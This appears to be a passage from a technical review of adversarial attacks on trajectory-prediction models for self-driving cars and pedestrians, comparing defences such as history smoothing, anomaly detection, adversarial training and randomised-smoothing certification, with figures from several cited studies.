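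Smoothing reduces only jagged changes. If an attack shifts successive positions 0.3 m forwards, 0.3 m back and 0.3 m forwards again, a three-point mean reduces the middle shift to 0.1 m. The same mean leaves a steady drift unchanged. The defences failed against the attack that hid a real lane change, because the altered path was already smooth, but they worked against the faked braking, which depended on a fluctuating speed.

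The type of extra training data also matters. In *AdvDO*, Cao and colleagues used their vehicle model to generate drivable variations of recorded trajectories, and training on these reduced AgentFormer's ADE in normal traffic from 1.83 to 1.69 m. Drivable variations seem to teach a model about traffic, whereas random shifts also teach it patterns that no driver produces. More varied real data may help too, as Schumann and colleagues measured a smaller loss under attack for Wayformer, AutoBot and FJMP after training on Argoverse 2.

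### Detecting altered histories

Smoothing histories only at test time needs no retraining, so it is easier to add to an existing forecaster. But when Zhang and colleagues smoothed every history this way, prediction error fell by 13% under attack and rose by 28% without an attack. They therefore added a detector that flags a history if the variance of its acceleration exceeds a threshold, and the system smooths only the flagged histories.

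The detector caught 88% of attacked histories and wrongly flagged 27% of normal ones. With the detector, smoothing reduced the error on attacked histories by 12% and raised the error on normal ones by only 6%.

A false alarm does little harm if the only response is smoothing, but it would do much more if the ego vehicle slowed down at every alarm. If false alarms were independent across cars, a scene with ten normal cars would produce at least one 96% of the time. If one history in 10,000 came from an attack, only about one alarm in 3,000 would be genuine.

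The false alarms arise because acceleration also changes in ordinary driving. An ApolloScape history has six positions, from which the detector can compute four accelerations. For a car that drives steadily and then brakes at 3 m/s² for a red light, these are 0, 0, −3 and −3 m/s², with a variance of 2.25. If an attack on a car travelling at constant speed moves its second-newest position back by 0.2 m and its newest forwards by 0.2 m, the accelerations become 0, 0, −0.8 and 2.4 m/s², with a variance of only 1.44. Any threshold low enough to catch this attack also flags the car that brakes for the light.

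An attacker who knows about the detector can avoid it entirely. For example, the attack can move the oldest position back by 1 m, the newest forwards by 1 m, and the others in proportion. A car driving at constant speed then still appears to do so, but 0.8 m/s faster. The variance is zero, and smoothing does not change the line. A forecaster that extends this motion misses the recorded future by an average of 2.4 m over three seconds.

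A filter that uses only the shape of a car's motion history cannot remove the error when an attacker falsifies the data to make the car appear faster. If the attacker actually drives the altered path, the car does go faster, and there may be no error to remove.

Zhang and colleagues chose their threshold using randomly perturbed histories, and they don't report an attack that tries to keep the variance low. The 88% therefore describes attackers who don't try to avoid the detector. Later attacks are harder to spot. *SA-Attack* is designed to produce smooth trajectories, and *Safe Driving Adversarial Trajectory Can Mislead* (2024) criticises earlier attacks because anomaly detectors can easily recognise them. Fan, Wang and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, generate attacks with a pair of competing networks.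 One network in such a pair normally learns to produce examples that the other can't distinguish from real ones, which should also help the attacks evade a detector.

A learned detector could pick up subtler signs than variance. *Learning Representation for Anomaly Detection of Vehicle Trajectories* (2023) tests whether such detectors recognise kinds of attack absent from their training data. This is a harder test than applying a fixed threshold to familiar patterns. However, the attacks the paper describes aim only to increase the forecast error, whereas an attacker who could query the detector would also try to evade it.

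### Training on attacks

Adversarial training attacks the model while it learns. Formally, it looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise the loss $L$ under the worst permitted change to each history:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in C} L\big(M_\theta(X+\delta),Y\big)\Big].$$

Adversarial training runs a short attack at every training step to find a damaging perturbation $\delta$, then updates the model's parameters so that it forecasts correctly despite $\delta$. Zhang and colleagues decided against this method because it takes a lot of computation and a model trained to resist one attack goal may not resist another.

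The training formula pairs an altered past with the recorded future, which is appropriate when the data has been falsified. But if a driver really drove the altered history, the same training could teach the model to predict that a car that has just sped up will continue as if it hadn't.

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*, identify three further difficulties for generative forecasters, and combine their remedies in a method called RobustTraj:

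- Random sampling makes the attack's gradient noisy, so the model trains on poor attacks. RobustTraj avoids this by attacking the forecast from the most likely hidden values.
- Training can become unstable. The altered histories change whenever the model does, and a small shift in position can greatly change the network's internal encoding of the history. If the encoding becomes too noisy, the model may learn to ignore it. Cao and colleagues showed this with a model that completes handwritten digits from their top-left quarter. After training on adversarial noise, it drew digits that no longer depended on the quarter it was given. RobustTraj penalises differences between the encodings of the original and altered histories, and trains on unattacked data at the same time.
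- Forecasts for normal traffic get worse. RobustTraj adds drivable variations of the recorded trajectories to limit this.

The first two remedies change the training objective to

$$L(X+\delta,Y)+L(X,Y)+\beta\,\lVert f(X+\delta)-f(X)\rVert ,$$

where $f$ is the part of the network that encodes the history and $\beta$ is 0.1.

The table shows results on nuScenes for a small version of AgentFormer without a map, as the remedies are added one at a time. The attack can shift each position by up to 1 m, with no limits on acceleration or turning. The figures are the ADE, in metres, of the best of five predicted paths.

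| Training | No attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.05 | 11.53 |
| Basic adversarial training | 2.78 | 9.20 |
| Attack through the most likely hidden values | 2.55 | 4.35 |
| Also a penalty on changes in the encoding | 2.31 | 4.28 |
| Also unattacked data | 2.19 | 3.83 |
| Also drivable variations | 2.11 | 3.82 |

About 90% of the improvement over basic adversarial training comes from the better attack, while the other remedies mainly restore accuracy in normal traffic. Basic adversarial training therefore did poorly mostly because its search for attacks was weak, so its result is little evidence of whether forecasters can learn to resist attacks.

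RobustTraj reduced the full AgentFormer's error under a 0.5 m attack by 46%, from 5.09 to 2.73 m, and raised its normal error by 3%. For a 1 m attack, it reduced the error by 67%, from 8.57 to 2.86 m, and raised the normal error by 5%.

Better knowledge of where the car is going can't easily explain such a low error. A nuScenes history contains four positions over 1.5 seconds, so a 1 m attack can make a car seem 1.3 m/s faster or slower while its motion still looks perfectly steady. Two cars whose speeds differ by 2.7 m/s can therefore appear to have the same history. If both keep their speed for six seconds, any single forecast path must miss at least one of them by an average of 5.3 m or more.

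RobustTraj can score 2.86 m partly because only the best of its five paths counts. A model can do well by spreading its paths over a wider range of speeds, without identifying the correct one. The map and surrounding traffic may also give clues to the car's real speed, or the attack may have missed this pattern. Scoring the most probable path, or measuring how far apart the five paths are, would help to separate these explanations. The distinction matters because a planner has to allow for all five paths and may drive more hesitantly if they are widely spread.

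Cao and colleagues also connected the forecaster to a planner. Attacks caused collisions in all ten scenes when the planner used the ordinary AgentFormer, and in none when it used the retrained one. This is encouraging, but zero collisions in ten scenes is compatible with a true collision rate of up to about one in four. The test also included only scenes in which the ordinary model had crashed, so it can't show whether retraining causes new crashes elsewhere.

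### Training guided by driving behaviour

Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-supervised Semantics-guided Adversarial Training for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, try to make a forecaster still recognise what a driver is doing when the recorded positions are wrong. They extend LaneGCN with a network that compresses each scene into three parts: the driver's time gap to the car ahead, the driver's direction (straight, left or right), and everything else. Adversarial training uses labels for the first two parts where they are available, and gives these labels more weight if an attack has changed the predicted direction.

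They tested the method on Argoverse 1, Argoverse 2 and ApolloScape, with shifts of up to 1 m. They report that it reduced errors under attack by 32 to 73%, although the smallest reduction in their results is 26%, for ADE on ApolloScape. In normal traffic, the method increased ADE by 5% on ApolloScape, 22% on Argoverse 1 and 52% on Argoverse 2, where it rose from 0.79 to 1.20 m.

The labels made little difference when the models trained on attacks that maximised ADE and then faced attacks along the road. Ordinary adversarial training left an error of 2.66 m, compared with 1.49 m for the new network without labels and 1.45 m with them. The labels helped more against the ADE attack itself, reducing the error from 3.48 to 3.24 m.

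Most of the benefit against lengthwise attacks therefore came from compressing the scene. Jiao and colleagues point out that compression filters out rapid fluctuations. Because Argoverse records ten positions per second, some of the benefit probably comes from removing motion that no car could produce.

Training against lengthwise attacks also protected the model from sideways ones, reducing the sideways error from 1.66 to 0.52 m, slightly less than the 0.59 m left by training against sideways attacks. Training against sideways attacks was less effective against lengthwise ones, leaving an error of 2.52 m, compared with 1.30 m after training against lengthwise attacks. The forecaster's main weakness thus seems to be in how it infers speed. Changes to the speed history are also the alterations most likely to be good evidence for a different future.

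According to *CaDeT*, prediction models are sensitive to small perturbations in large part because of misleading associations in the training data. It tries to separate features that stay reliable in new settings from those that don't. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* lists a defence based on total direct effect, a measure from causal inference that compares the output for the actual input with the output for a hypothetical one, while holding intermediate variables fixed. In principle, this can isolate the influence of one input from a bias the model has learned.

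In *Curb Your Attention*, Ahmadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026) estimate which road users influence one another and use this to limit the effect of irrelevant ones. Such a filter addresses the weakness that Roelofs and colleagues found by removing irrelevant road users, and it might stop an adversarial vehicle from distorting the forecast for a third car. It can do little to protect the forecast for the adversarial vehicle itself, because that forecast depends mainly on the vehicle's own history.

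### Whether the attacker adapted to the defence

A defence looks stronger than it is if the attack doesn't account for it. A fair test requires at least recomputing the attack on the defended forecaster, and a stricter one requires designing a new attack around the defence's likely weak point.

The main experiments mostly meet the minimum. Zhang and colleagues included the smoothing in their attack, and Jiao and colleagues assume the attacker has full knowledge of the system. The tests of RobustTraj and *AdvDO* also use attacks based on the model's gradients. The variance detector is the clearest exception, since an attacker could limit variance as easily as existing attacks limit acceleration.

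Cao and colleagues argue in the RobustTraj paper that Zhang and colleagues' defences are less effective against adaptive attacks, but the paper's figures show only a small difference. Augmentation and smoothing reduced AgentFormer's error under attack by 19% with a 0.5 m bound and 23% with a 1 m bound, close to the original 26%.

Retraining can also make a model's gradients less useful to an attacker without making its forecasts more reliable. RobustTraj uses two gradient steps in training and twenty in the test, after which the error stops growing. The search has therefore converged, but a different search might still find a larger error. The particle swarm method from 2022 would be a useful check because it needs no gradients. If it caused larger errors than the gradient attack, the defence would have hidden part of the weakness from the gradient attack. The steady-drift attack described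 above would be even easier to try because it requires no search.

More recent work has partly moved away from these defences. In *TrajRS*, Zhang and colleagues (a different team) argue that defences without guarantees often fail against stronger, targeted attacks. Schumann and colleagues average forecasts over noisy copies of the history. No one appears to have published a test of the training, filtering and detection methods using attacks designed around each method's weak point.

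### Which gains would survive drivable attacks

Most of the large improvements come from tests with attacks that can produce impossible motion. Cao and colleagues also tested RobustTraj against Zhang and colleagues' original attack, which limits acceleration using statistics from the recordings. The figures are for the full AgentFormer with a 1 m bound.

| Defence | ADE under the motion-limited attack |
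|---|---|
| None | 3.34 m |
| Augmentation and smoothing | 3.44 m |
| Basic adversarial training | 3.52 m |
| RobustTraj | 2.21 m |

When the attack was restricted by statistical limits on motion, augmentation and smoothing no longer helped, and basic adversarial training slightly increased the error. RobustTraj still reduced the error by 34%, about half its percentage reduction under the less restricted attack, but the reduction in metres fell from 5.7 m to 1.1 m. Even this benefit may not carry over fully to attacks that use only trajectories a real car could drive, because the statistical limits allow some impossible motion and the search within them is weak.

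*AdvDO* provides the most direct evidence, because Cao and colleagues trained and tested AgentFormer on attacks that alter a car's controls. The training reduced ADE under attack by 25%, from 3.39 to 2.54 m. They describe this as a 54% gain in robustness, which is the share of the attack's added error that the training removed.

The realism of the training attacks made a clear difference. When Cao and colleagues trained AgentFormer on Zhang and colleagues' position attack instead of drivable attacks, its ADE under the position attack was 2.72 m, compared with 2.34 m for the undefended model. Training on drivable attacks gave an ADE of 2.42 m, which was better but still no improvement on the undefended model, so the gain from that training was specific to the kind of attack the model had seen.

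The cost in normal traffic was high. The miss rate without an attack rose from 28.2% to 35.1%, while the miss rate under attack fell from 44.0% to 36.4%. If training raises the normal error by $c$ and lowers the attacked error by $g$, it reduces the average error only when the share of attacked histories exceeds

$$p=\frac{c}{c+g}.$$

| Defence and test | Normal traffic | Under attack | Break-even share |
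|---|---|---|---|
| RobustTraj, shifts up to 1 m | 1.86 → 1.95 m | 8.57 → 2.86 m | 2% |
| RobustTraj, motion-limited attack | 1.86 → 1.95 m | 3.34 → 2.21 m | 7% |
| Jiao and colleagues, ADE attack on Argoverse 2 | 0.79 → 1.20 m | 4.52 → 2.67 m | 18% |
| *AdvDO*, control perturbation | 28.2 → 35.1% missed | 44.0 → 36.4% missed | 48% |

The *AdvDO* training would reduce the total number of misses only if nearly half of all histories came from an attack. A developer might still accept a higher average error to prevent a few very dangerous forecasts, but would need evidence that the training prevents such forecasts in particular.

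The loss of accuracy may also mean that the model learned to discount real changes in speed, which would make it worse in normal traffic. Doing so can lower its measured error in this test because the attack fixes the car's state only at the start of the history. Testing the retrained model with the car's final state fixed would show how much of the gain remains.

Smoothing and variance detection would probably lose most of their value against drivable attacks, because a real car already moves smoothly. RobustTraj is the most likely to remain useful, since it still worked under the motion limits and reduced accuracy only slightly in normal traffic. Its benefit would probably be closer to the 1.1 m in that test than to the 5.7 m in the test that allowed freer motion, and some of it may come from spreading the five paths more widely.

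## Averaging over noise and mathematical guarantees

When an attack fails to mislead a forecaster, a better attack might still succeed. A mathematical guarantee limits the effect of every permitted change to the history, including changes nobody has tried.

Bahari, Saadatnejad and colleagues developed such a guarantee for pedestrian forecasters in *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction* (2024). In an experiment for the paper's 2025 version, a gradient attack raised the average FDE of EqMotion, a neural network, from 1.12 to 1.73 m. A stronger attack might raise it further. For a modified EqMotion, the researchers calculated that no attack of the same size could push the error above 1.87 m. These figures describe different models, so the small gap doesn't show that the limit is tight. Attacking the modified model would be a better test of that.

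### How averaging limits a forecast

The modification is randomised smoothing, which replaces a single forecast with an average over many noisy copies of the history. If $f$ is the original forecaster and $x$ the recorded history, the smoothed forecaster is

$$g(x)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big],\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

The method adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every recorded coordinate and averages the forecaster's predictions over that noise. The exact average cannot be calculated for a neural network, so in practice the software runs the forecaster on $N$ noisy copies of the recorded coordinates and takes the mean of the predictions. The method needs no retraining or access to the network's internals.

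If each output coordinate lies between a minimum $l$ and a maximum $u$, averaging limits how far the output can move. Suppose an attack moves the history by a total distance $R$, the square root of the sum of the squared shifts.

1. The noisy copies of the original history form a cloud around it, and the noisy copies of the attacked history form an identical cloud whose centre is $R$ away.
2. The two clouds overlap. The share they have in common is $2\Phi(-R/2\sigma)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. This share contributes equally to both averages.
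3. In the worst case, the forecaster returns $u$ everywhere in the rest of one cloud and $l$ everywhere in the rest of the other.

The averages can therefore differ by at most

$$|g(x+\delta)-g(x)|\;\le\;(u-l)\,\big(2\Phi(R/2\sigma)-1\big).$$

For example, a forecaster might predict how far to the left or right a pedestrian will be, with its output clipped to 4 m on either side, so $u-l$ is 8 m. If $\sigma$ is 0.2 m and the attack moves the history by 0.1 m, then $\Phi(0.25)$ is 0.599 and the averaged forecast can move by at most $8\times0.197$, or about 1.6 m. Without averaging, there is no guarantee against a jump of 8 m. Doubling the noise halves the limit to 0.8 m, but it also hides more of the pedestrian's real motion. With enough noise, the forecast would be very robust but useless, because it would hardly depend on the history.

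Bahari and colleagues use a slightly tighter version of this formula, which accounts for where the averaged forecast lies between $l$ and $u$. They set $l$ and $u$ to the smallest and largest outputs on the training data and clip anything outside that range. This approach is less practical for cars, because if a car could be anywhere from 0 to 100 m ahead after five seconds, the calculation above would give a limit of 20 m.

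Their alternative is to take the median of each coordinate, which needs no clipping. When the history moves by up to $R$, the median stays between the $\Phi(-R/\sigma)$ and $\Phi(R/\sigma)$ percentiles of the original noisy forecasts. With the same numbers as before, these are the 31st and 69th percentiles. In their experiments, the median gave considerably narrower limits than the mean.

Averaging only removes some kinds of sensitivity. For example, a forecaster might extend a straight line through the last two positions. Its forecast for 12 steps ahead is 13 times the last position minus 12 times the one before, so a total change of 0.1 m in these positions can move the forecast by $0.1\times\sqrt{13^2+12^2}$, or 1.8 m. Averaging leaves this forecaster unchanged because the random errors cancel out. The bound guaranteed by median smoothing is also 1.8 m, whatever the noise level. Smoothing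 can help when a network's forecast changes sharply with small details of a history, but not when it depends steadily on a car's apparent speed.

The permitted change is also much smaller than in most attacks on cars. A total of 0.1 m, spread evenly over nine positions, allows a shift of 3.3 cm at each. If an attack may shift every position by 1 m, the total is 3 m, and with $\sigma$ at 0.2 m the formula would allow the forecast to move across its whole range. Limiting the movement to 20% of that range, as in the worked example, would take noise with a standard deviation of 6 m, which is wider than a lane.

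### Tests on left turns and roundabouts

In March 2026, Schumann and colleagues tested smoothing as a practical defence for models that predict cars' trajectories, but did not calculate a mathematical guarantee. Bahari and colleagues had applied smoothing to pedestrian trajectory prediction two years earlier, although Schumann and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, nobody had used it for trajectory prediction before.

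They averaged over 20 noisy copies of the car's recorded path and compared two kinds of noise. Position noise shifts each recorded position separately. Control noise alters the car's acceleration and steering, so the noisy copies are smoother. At ten positions per second, independent position noise of 0.25 m implies random accelerations of about 60 m/s², which would not appear in a forecaster's training data from normal traffic. The attacks altered the car's controls in ways that still let it reach its recorded future positions.

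The table gives the ADE in metres at the lowest noise level, which was equivalent to 0.25 m.

| Forecaster and dataset | Noise | No attack | 0.25 m attack | 1 m attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, rounD | None | 0.116 | 4.989 | 6.335 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Position | 0.341 | 1.405 | 2.708 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control | 0.533 | 2.822 | 4.880 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | Control, also in training | 0.376 | 0.487 | 1.104 |
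| ADAPT, rounD | None | 0.537 | 0.655 | 0.747 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Position | 1.504 | 1.582 | 1.644 |
| ADAPT, rounD | Control | 0.494 | 0.541 | 0.569 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | None | 0.473 | 0.663 | 2.057 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Position | 0.471 | 0.637 | 2.020 |
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | Control | 0.637 | 0.749 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | None | 1.169 | 1.867 | 2.952 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | Position | 1.420 | 1.617 | 2.723 |
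| ADAPT, L-GAP | Control | 1.164 | 1.509 | 1.428 |

Trajectron++ improved most at the roundabouts, where using control noise in both training and testing cut the error under a 0.25 m attack by 90%. Most of that gain appeared only after retraining. The training used one new noisy copy of each history per pass through the data, much like the data augmentation in earlier defences. Testing the retrained model without averaging would show whether averaging still reduces the error.

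On the left turns, smoothing barely helped Trajectron++. Position noise reduced its error under attack by only 1 to 4%, and control noise raised its error in all three columns above. ADAPT did better with control noise, which cut its error by 19% under the smaller attack and 52% under the larger one. No kind of noise worked best for both models, so a developer would have to test each kind on their own forecaster.

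More noise sometimes made predictions worse. When Schumann and colleagues raised the control noise to the equivalent of 1 m without retraining the model, Trajectron++'s error at the roundabouts under a 0.25 m attack rose to 10.6 m, twice its error with no defence.

They claim that smoothing doesn't reduce accuracy in normal traffic. This is true for ADAPT with control noise and for Trajectron++ on the left turns with position noise, but not for Trajectron++ at the roundabouts, where the version most resistant to attack had 3.2 times the original's error in normal traffic. They note this exception in their discussion but leave it out of the abstract.

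The defence increases the error without an attack by 26 cm, but the retrained Trajectron++ was still more accurate under the 0.25 m attack than the undefended ADAPT was without one. By the break-even calculation applied to earlier defences, it would reduce the average error if more than about 5% of histories came from such an attack. Real traffic presumably contains far fewer, so the reason to use this defence is to prevent rare, very large errors.

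### Whether the attacks took the averaging into account

Schumann and colleagues don't say whether they recomputed their attacks on the smoothed forecasters, but their results suggest that they didn't. Each attack starts from the unaltered history and is designed to increase the error, so an attack computed on the smoothed model should rarely reduce the error. Yet when Trajectron++ was trained and tested with the highest control noise, an attack reduced its error at the roundabouts from 0.916 to 0.892 m. When ADAPT used the highest position noise, the largest attack reduced its error on the left turns from 6.58 to 5.72 m.

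ADAPT with control noise also had a smaller error under a 1 m attack (1.43 m) than under a 0.5 m attack (1.56 m). The larger bound permits every change that the smaller one does, so a good search should find an attack at least as strong. The random noise could have hindered the search, but a simpler explanation is that the attacks were made for the original models.

If so, the results describe an attacker who doesn't know about the defence. An attacker who knew about it could average the gradient over many noisy copies, which would take roughly 20 times as much computation. The distinction matters most for the 90% reduction, because retraining produced a different network and the old attack may simply have transferred badly to it.

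At these noise levels, the mathematical guarantee is too weak to show whether smoothing protects a forecaster. An L-GAP history in the 2025 experiments had 12 positions, and shifting each by 0.25 m gives a total perturbation of 0.87 m (Euclidean norm). With noise of 0.25 m, the averaged forecast could move across 92% of its range without violating the guarantee. Smoothing may well protect a forecaster better than that, but only tests with an attack designed for the smoothed model could provide evidence.

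### Guarantees for pedestrian forecasters

Bahari and colleagues compute a box for each future position and guarantee that the smoothed forecast stays inside these boxes if the total change to one pedestrian's history is at most 0.1 m. The results below come from the first version of *Certified Human Trajectory Prediction*, in which each history had nine positions and the forecast covered the next 4.8 seconds.

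| Forecaster | FDE, original | FDE, smoothed | Guaranteed limit on FDE | Forecast collisions, smoothed | Guaranteed limit on collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Pool | 1.14 m | 1.23 m | 2.00 m | 9.0% | 49% |
| AutoBot | 1.14 m | 1.17 m | 2.05 m | 9.3% | 53% |
| EqMotion | 1.12 m | 1.14 m | 2.07 m | 10.6% | 57% |

Smoothing reduced accuracy only slightly, partly because Bahari and colleagues filter the noisy histories before passing them to the network. At an FDE of 1.2 m, this filter reduced the average half-diagonal of the final box from 1.20 to 0.78 m. The 2025 version replaces the filter with a diffusion model trained to remove noise from trajectories. The method is also fast enough for a car, since EqMotion processed 100 noisy copies in under a tenth of a second on one graphics card.

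The collision limits are much looser because they count every case in which a neighbour's actual position falls inside a box, even if no permitted attack could move the forecast there. In crowded scenes, boxes this large will often contain someone.

The guarantee from the median holds with certainty when the percentiles are exact. But Bahari and colleagues estimate them from 100 noisy copies, and their published algorithm doesn't allow for sampling error, so the certainty doesn't extend to the boxes a car would calculate. To be 99% sure of covering the true 69th percentile of one coordinate, they would need to use roughly the 80th of the 100 sorted forecasts, which would make the boxes wider.

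*TrajPAC* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests a forecaster without modifying it. It makes random changes to the histories of a pedestrian and the neighbours, runs the forecaster on each changed version, and records the ADE. It then fits a linear function to these errors, with a margin wide enough to cover every sample. The forecaster passes if the function's maximum plus the margin is below a chosen limit.

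They check two properties. "Label robustness" requires every forecast to be within a set distance of the pedestrian's actual path, and "pure robustness" requires every forecast to be within a set distance of one that the model could have made from the unaltered history. In the main tests, these limits were 1 m and 0.5 m respectively, and each coordinate could change by up to 3 cm. For a history of eight positions, that allows a total change of 0.12 m, about the same as in the boxes of Bahari and colleagues.

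With 99% confidence, the linear function and its margin are wrong for at most 1% of randomly drawn changes, but an attacker doesn't choose changes at random. Eight positions have 16 coordinates, and a random draw has about a one in four billion chance of putting all 16 in the quarter of their range nearest a particular extreme. The linear function extends to these extremes, so the check can account for an effect that grows steadily, but it could miss a sudden jump near an extreme.

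Zhang and colleagues ran gradient attacks on Trajectron++ and AgentFormer and found no violation in any case that had passed. The calculated limits for label robustness were fairly tight, on average 0.20 to 0.38 m above the largest sampled error, depending on the forecaster. But the sampling is slow. Their formula requires about 20,000 samples for a pedestrian with five neighbours, and drawing 10,000 from a diffusion forecaster took around 20 hours, so they used fewer for that model. TrajPAC is therefore too slow to run in a car, but it can be used to check recorded scenes before release.

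*TrajRS*, by Zhang and colleagues from largely the same group, combines smoothing with a yes-or-no test. It adds noise to a history, checks whether the forecast is within a set distance of the actual future, and repeats this many times. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies pass, the guaranteed radius is

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

For any change to the history smaller than $R$, at least half of the noisy copies would still pass. The calculation replaces $p$ with a lower bound that holds with 99.9% confidence, to account for the sampling error that Bahari and colleagues ignore. With $\sigma$ at 0.3 m and 1,000 noisy copies, the radius $R$ can't exceed about 0.74 m even if every copy passes. For one pedestrian, Trajectron++ had a radius of 0.73 m with a 2 m limit on ADE. AgentFormer had no guarantee at that limit and a radius of 0.25 m with a 3 m limit.

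These radii are several times larger than those from the other two methods, but the property is weaker. Up to half of the noisy copies may fail, and the theorem doesn't directly cover the single path that the smoothed forecaster returns. The test also needs the actual future, which a car on the road doesn't have.

### When a pedestrian or car might turn

Averaging works badly when a car could plausibly take several distinct paths. Suppose a car approaches a junction, and the model predicts a right turn for half of the noisy copies and straight on for the other half. The average path runs diagonally between the two, perhaps across the corner of the pavement, where the car is unlikely to go.

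Schumann and colleagues describe their forecasters as returning a set of sampled paths, and their formula averages these sets across the noisy copies. If the first path in one set turns and the first path in another goes straight, their average is a path between the two. With independent samples, averaging 20 sets would also make the spread of the paths about 4.5 times smaller, so the planner would receive forecasts with less uncertainty than the original model's. Averaging could also lower the measured error. If a car goes straight and the forecasts veer equally to both sides, their average is nearly perfect even though every forecast was wrong.

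The median handles an uneven split better, because it follows the majority. But its guaranteed box can still become very large. With the 31st and 69th percentiles as limits, a turn that appears in 40% of the noisy forecasts falls inside the box. If the two paths end 15 m apart, the edges of the box are also 15 m apart.

If only 25% of the forecasts turn, the box excludes them and can be narrow. The guarantee is correct because no permitted attack can move the median to the turn. But a planner would be wrong to conclude from the narrow box that the car will go straight.

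The pedestrian methods try to keep different possible futures separate. The 2025 version of Bahari and colleagues' method smooths each of a model's numbered paths separately, assuming that each number always represents the same kind of behaviour. This assumption is reasonable for some networks but not for those that draw their paths at random. *TrajRS*, by Zhang and colleagues, instead groups all the forecasts and returns the most central path of each group, so every returned path is one the forecaster produced rather than an average that nobody would walk.

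### What a bound on forecast error leaves unproved

A stable forecast can be wrong. A model that always predicts that a pedestrian will stand still has a perfect stability guarantee, because no change to the history changes its forecast. Conformal prediction, another statistical method, addresses accuracy by drawing a region that contains the true future with a chosen frequency. As Bahari and colleagues point out, this guarantee depends on new data resembling the calibration data, and an attacker can make the new data differ.

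Comparing forecasts with the actual future prevents a model from scoring well by being stable but wrong, but the 2 m limit in *TrajRS* may be too generous. Suppose a pedestrian waits at the kerb for 1.5 seconds and then crosses at 1.4 m/s, while the model predicts no movement. The ADE over 4.8 seconds is 1.8 m, which is within the limit, even though the pedestrian ends up 4.6 m into the road.

Better mathematics also cannot make the guarantees arbitrarily strong. With the short histories in nuScenes, shifts of 1 m can make two cars with different speeds look identical. If both cars hold their speed, any single forecast must then miss one of them by more than 5 m. No valid guarantee for shifts of 1 m can therefore limit the error to less than 5 m, however good the forecaster is. A guarantee that the forecast hardly moves might also be undesirable if the car really drove the altered path, because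 the forecast should then change.

The guarantees' value also depends on how the planner uses them. If it treats every guaranteed box as occupied, the car might hardly move in a crowd, because in roughly half of the pedestrian scenes a box already contained another person. If it ignores the boxes and uses only the central predicted path, an error of 1 m that the guarantee permits could still change whether the car brakes. The guarantees cover only one forecast at a time and only changes to recorded positions, so they don't cover a false map, a missed detection or a pedestrian who changes their mind.

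Zhang and colleagues leave the link between verified forecasts and safe driving to future work. Making that link would require a proof about the car's actions, for example that the planner keeps enough distance to stop for every forecast inside the boxes. Even if the forecast were perfectly stable, the proof would also need assumptions about how quickly other people can brake, turn or step into the road.
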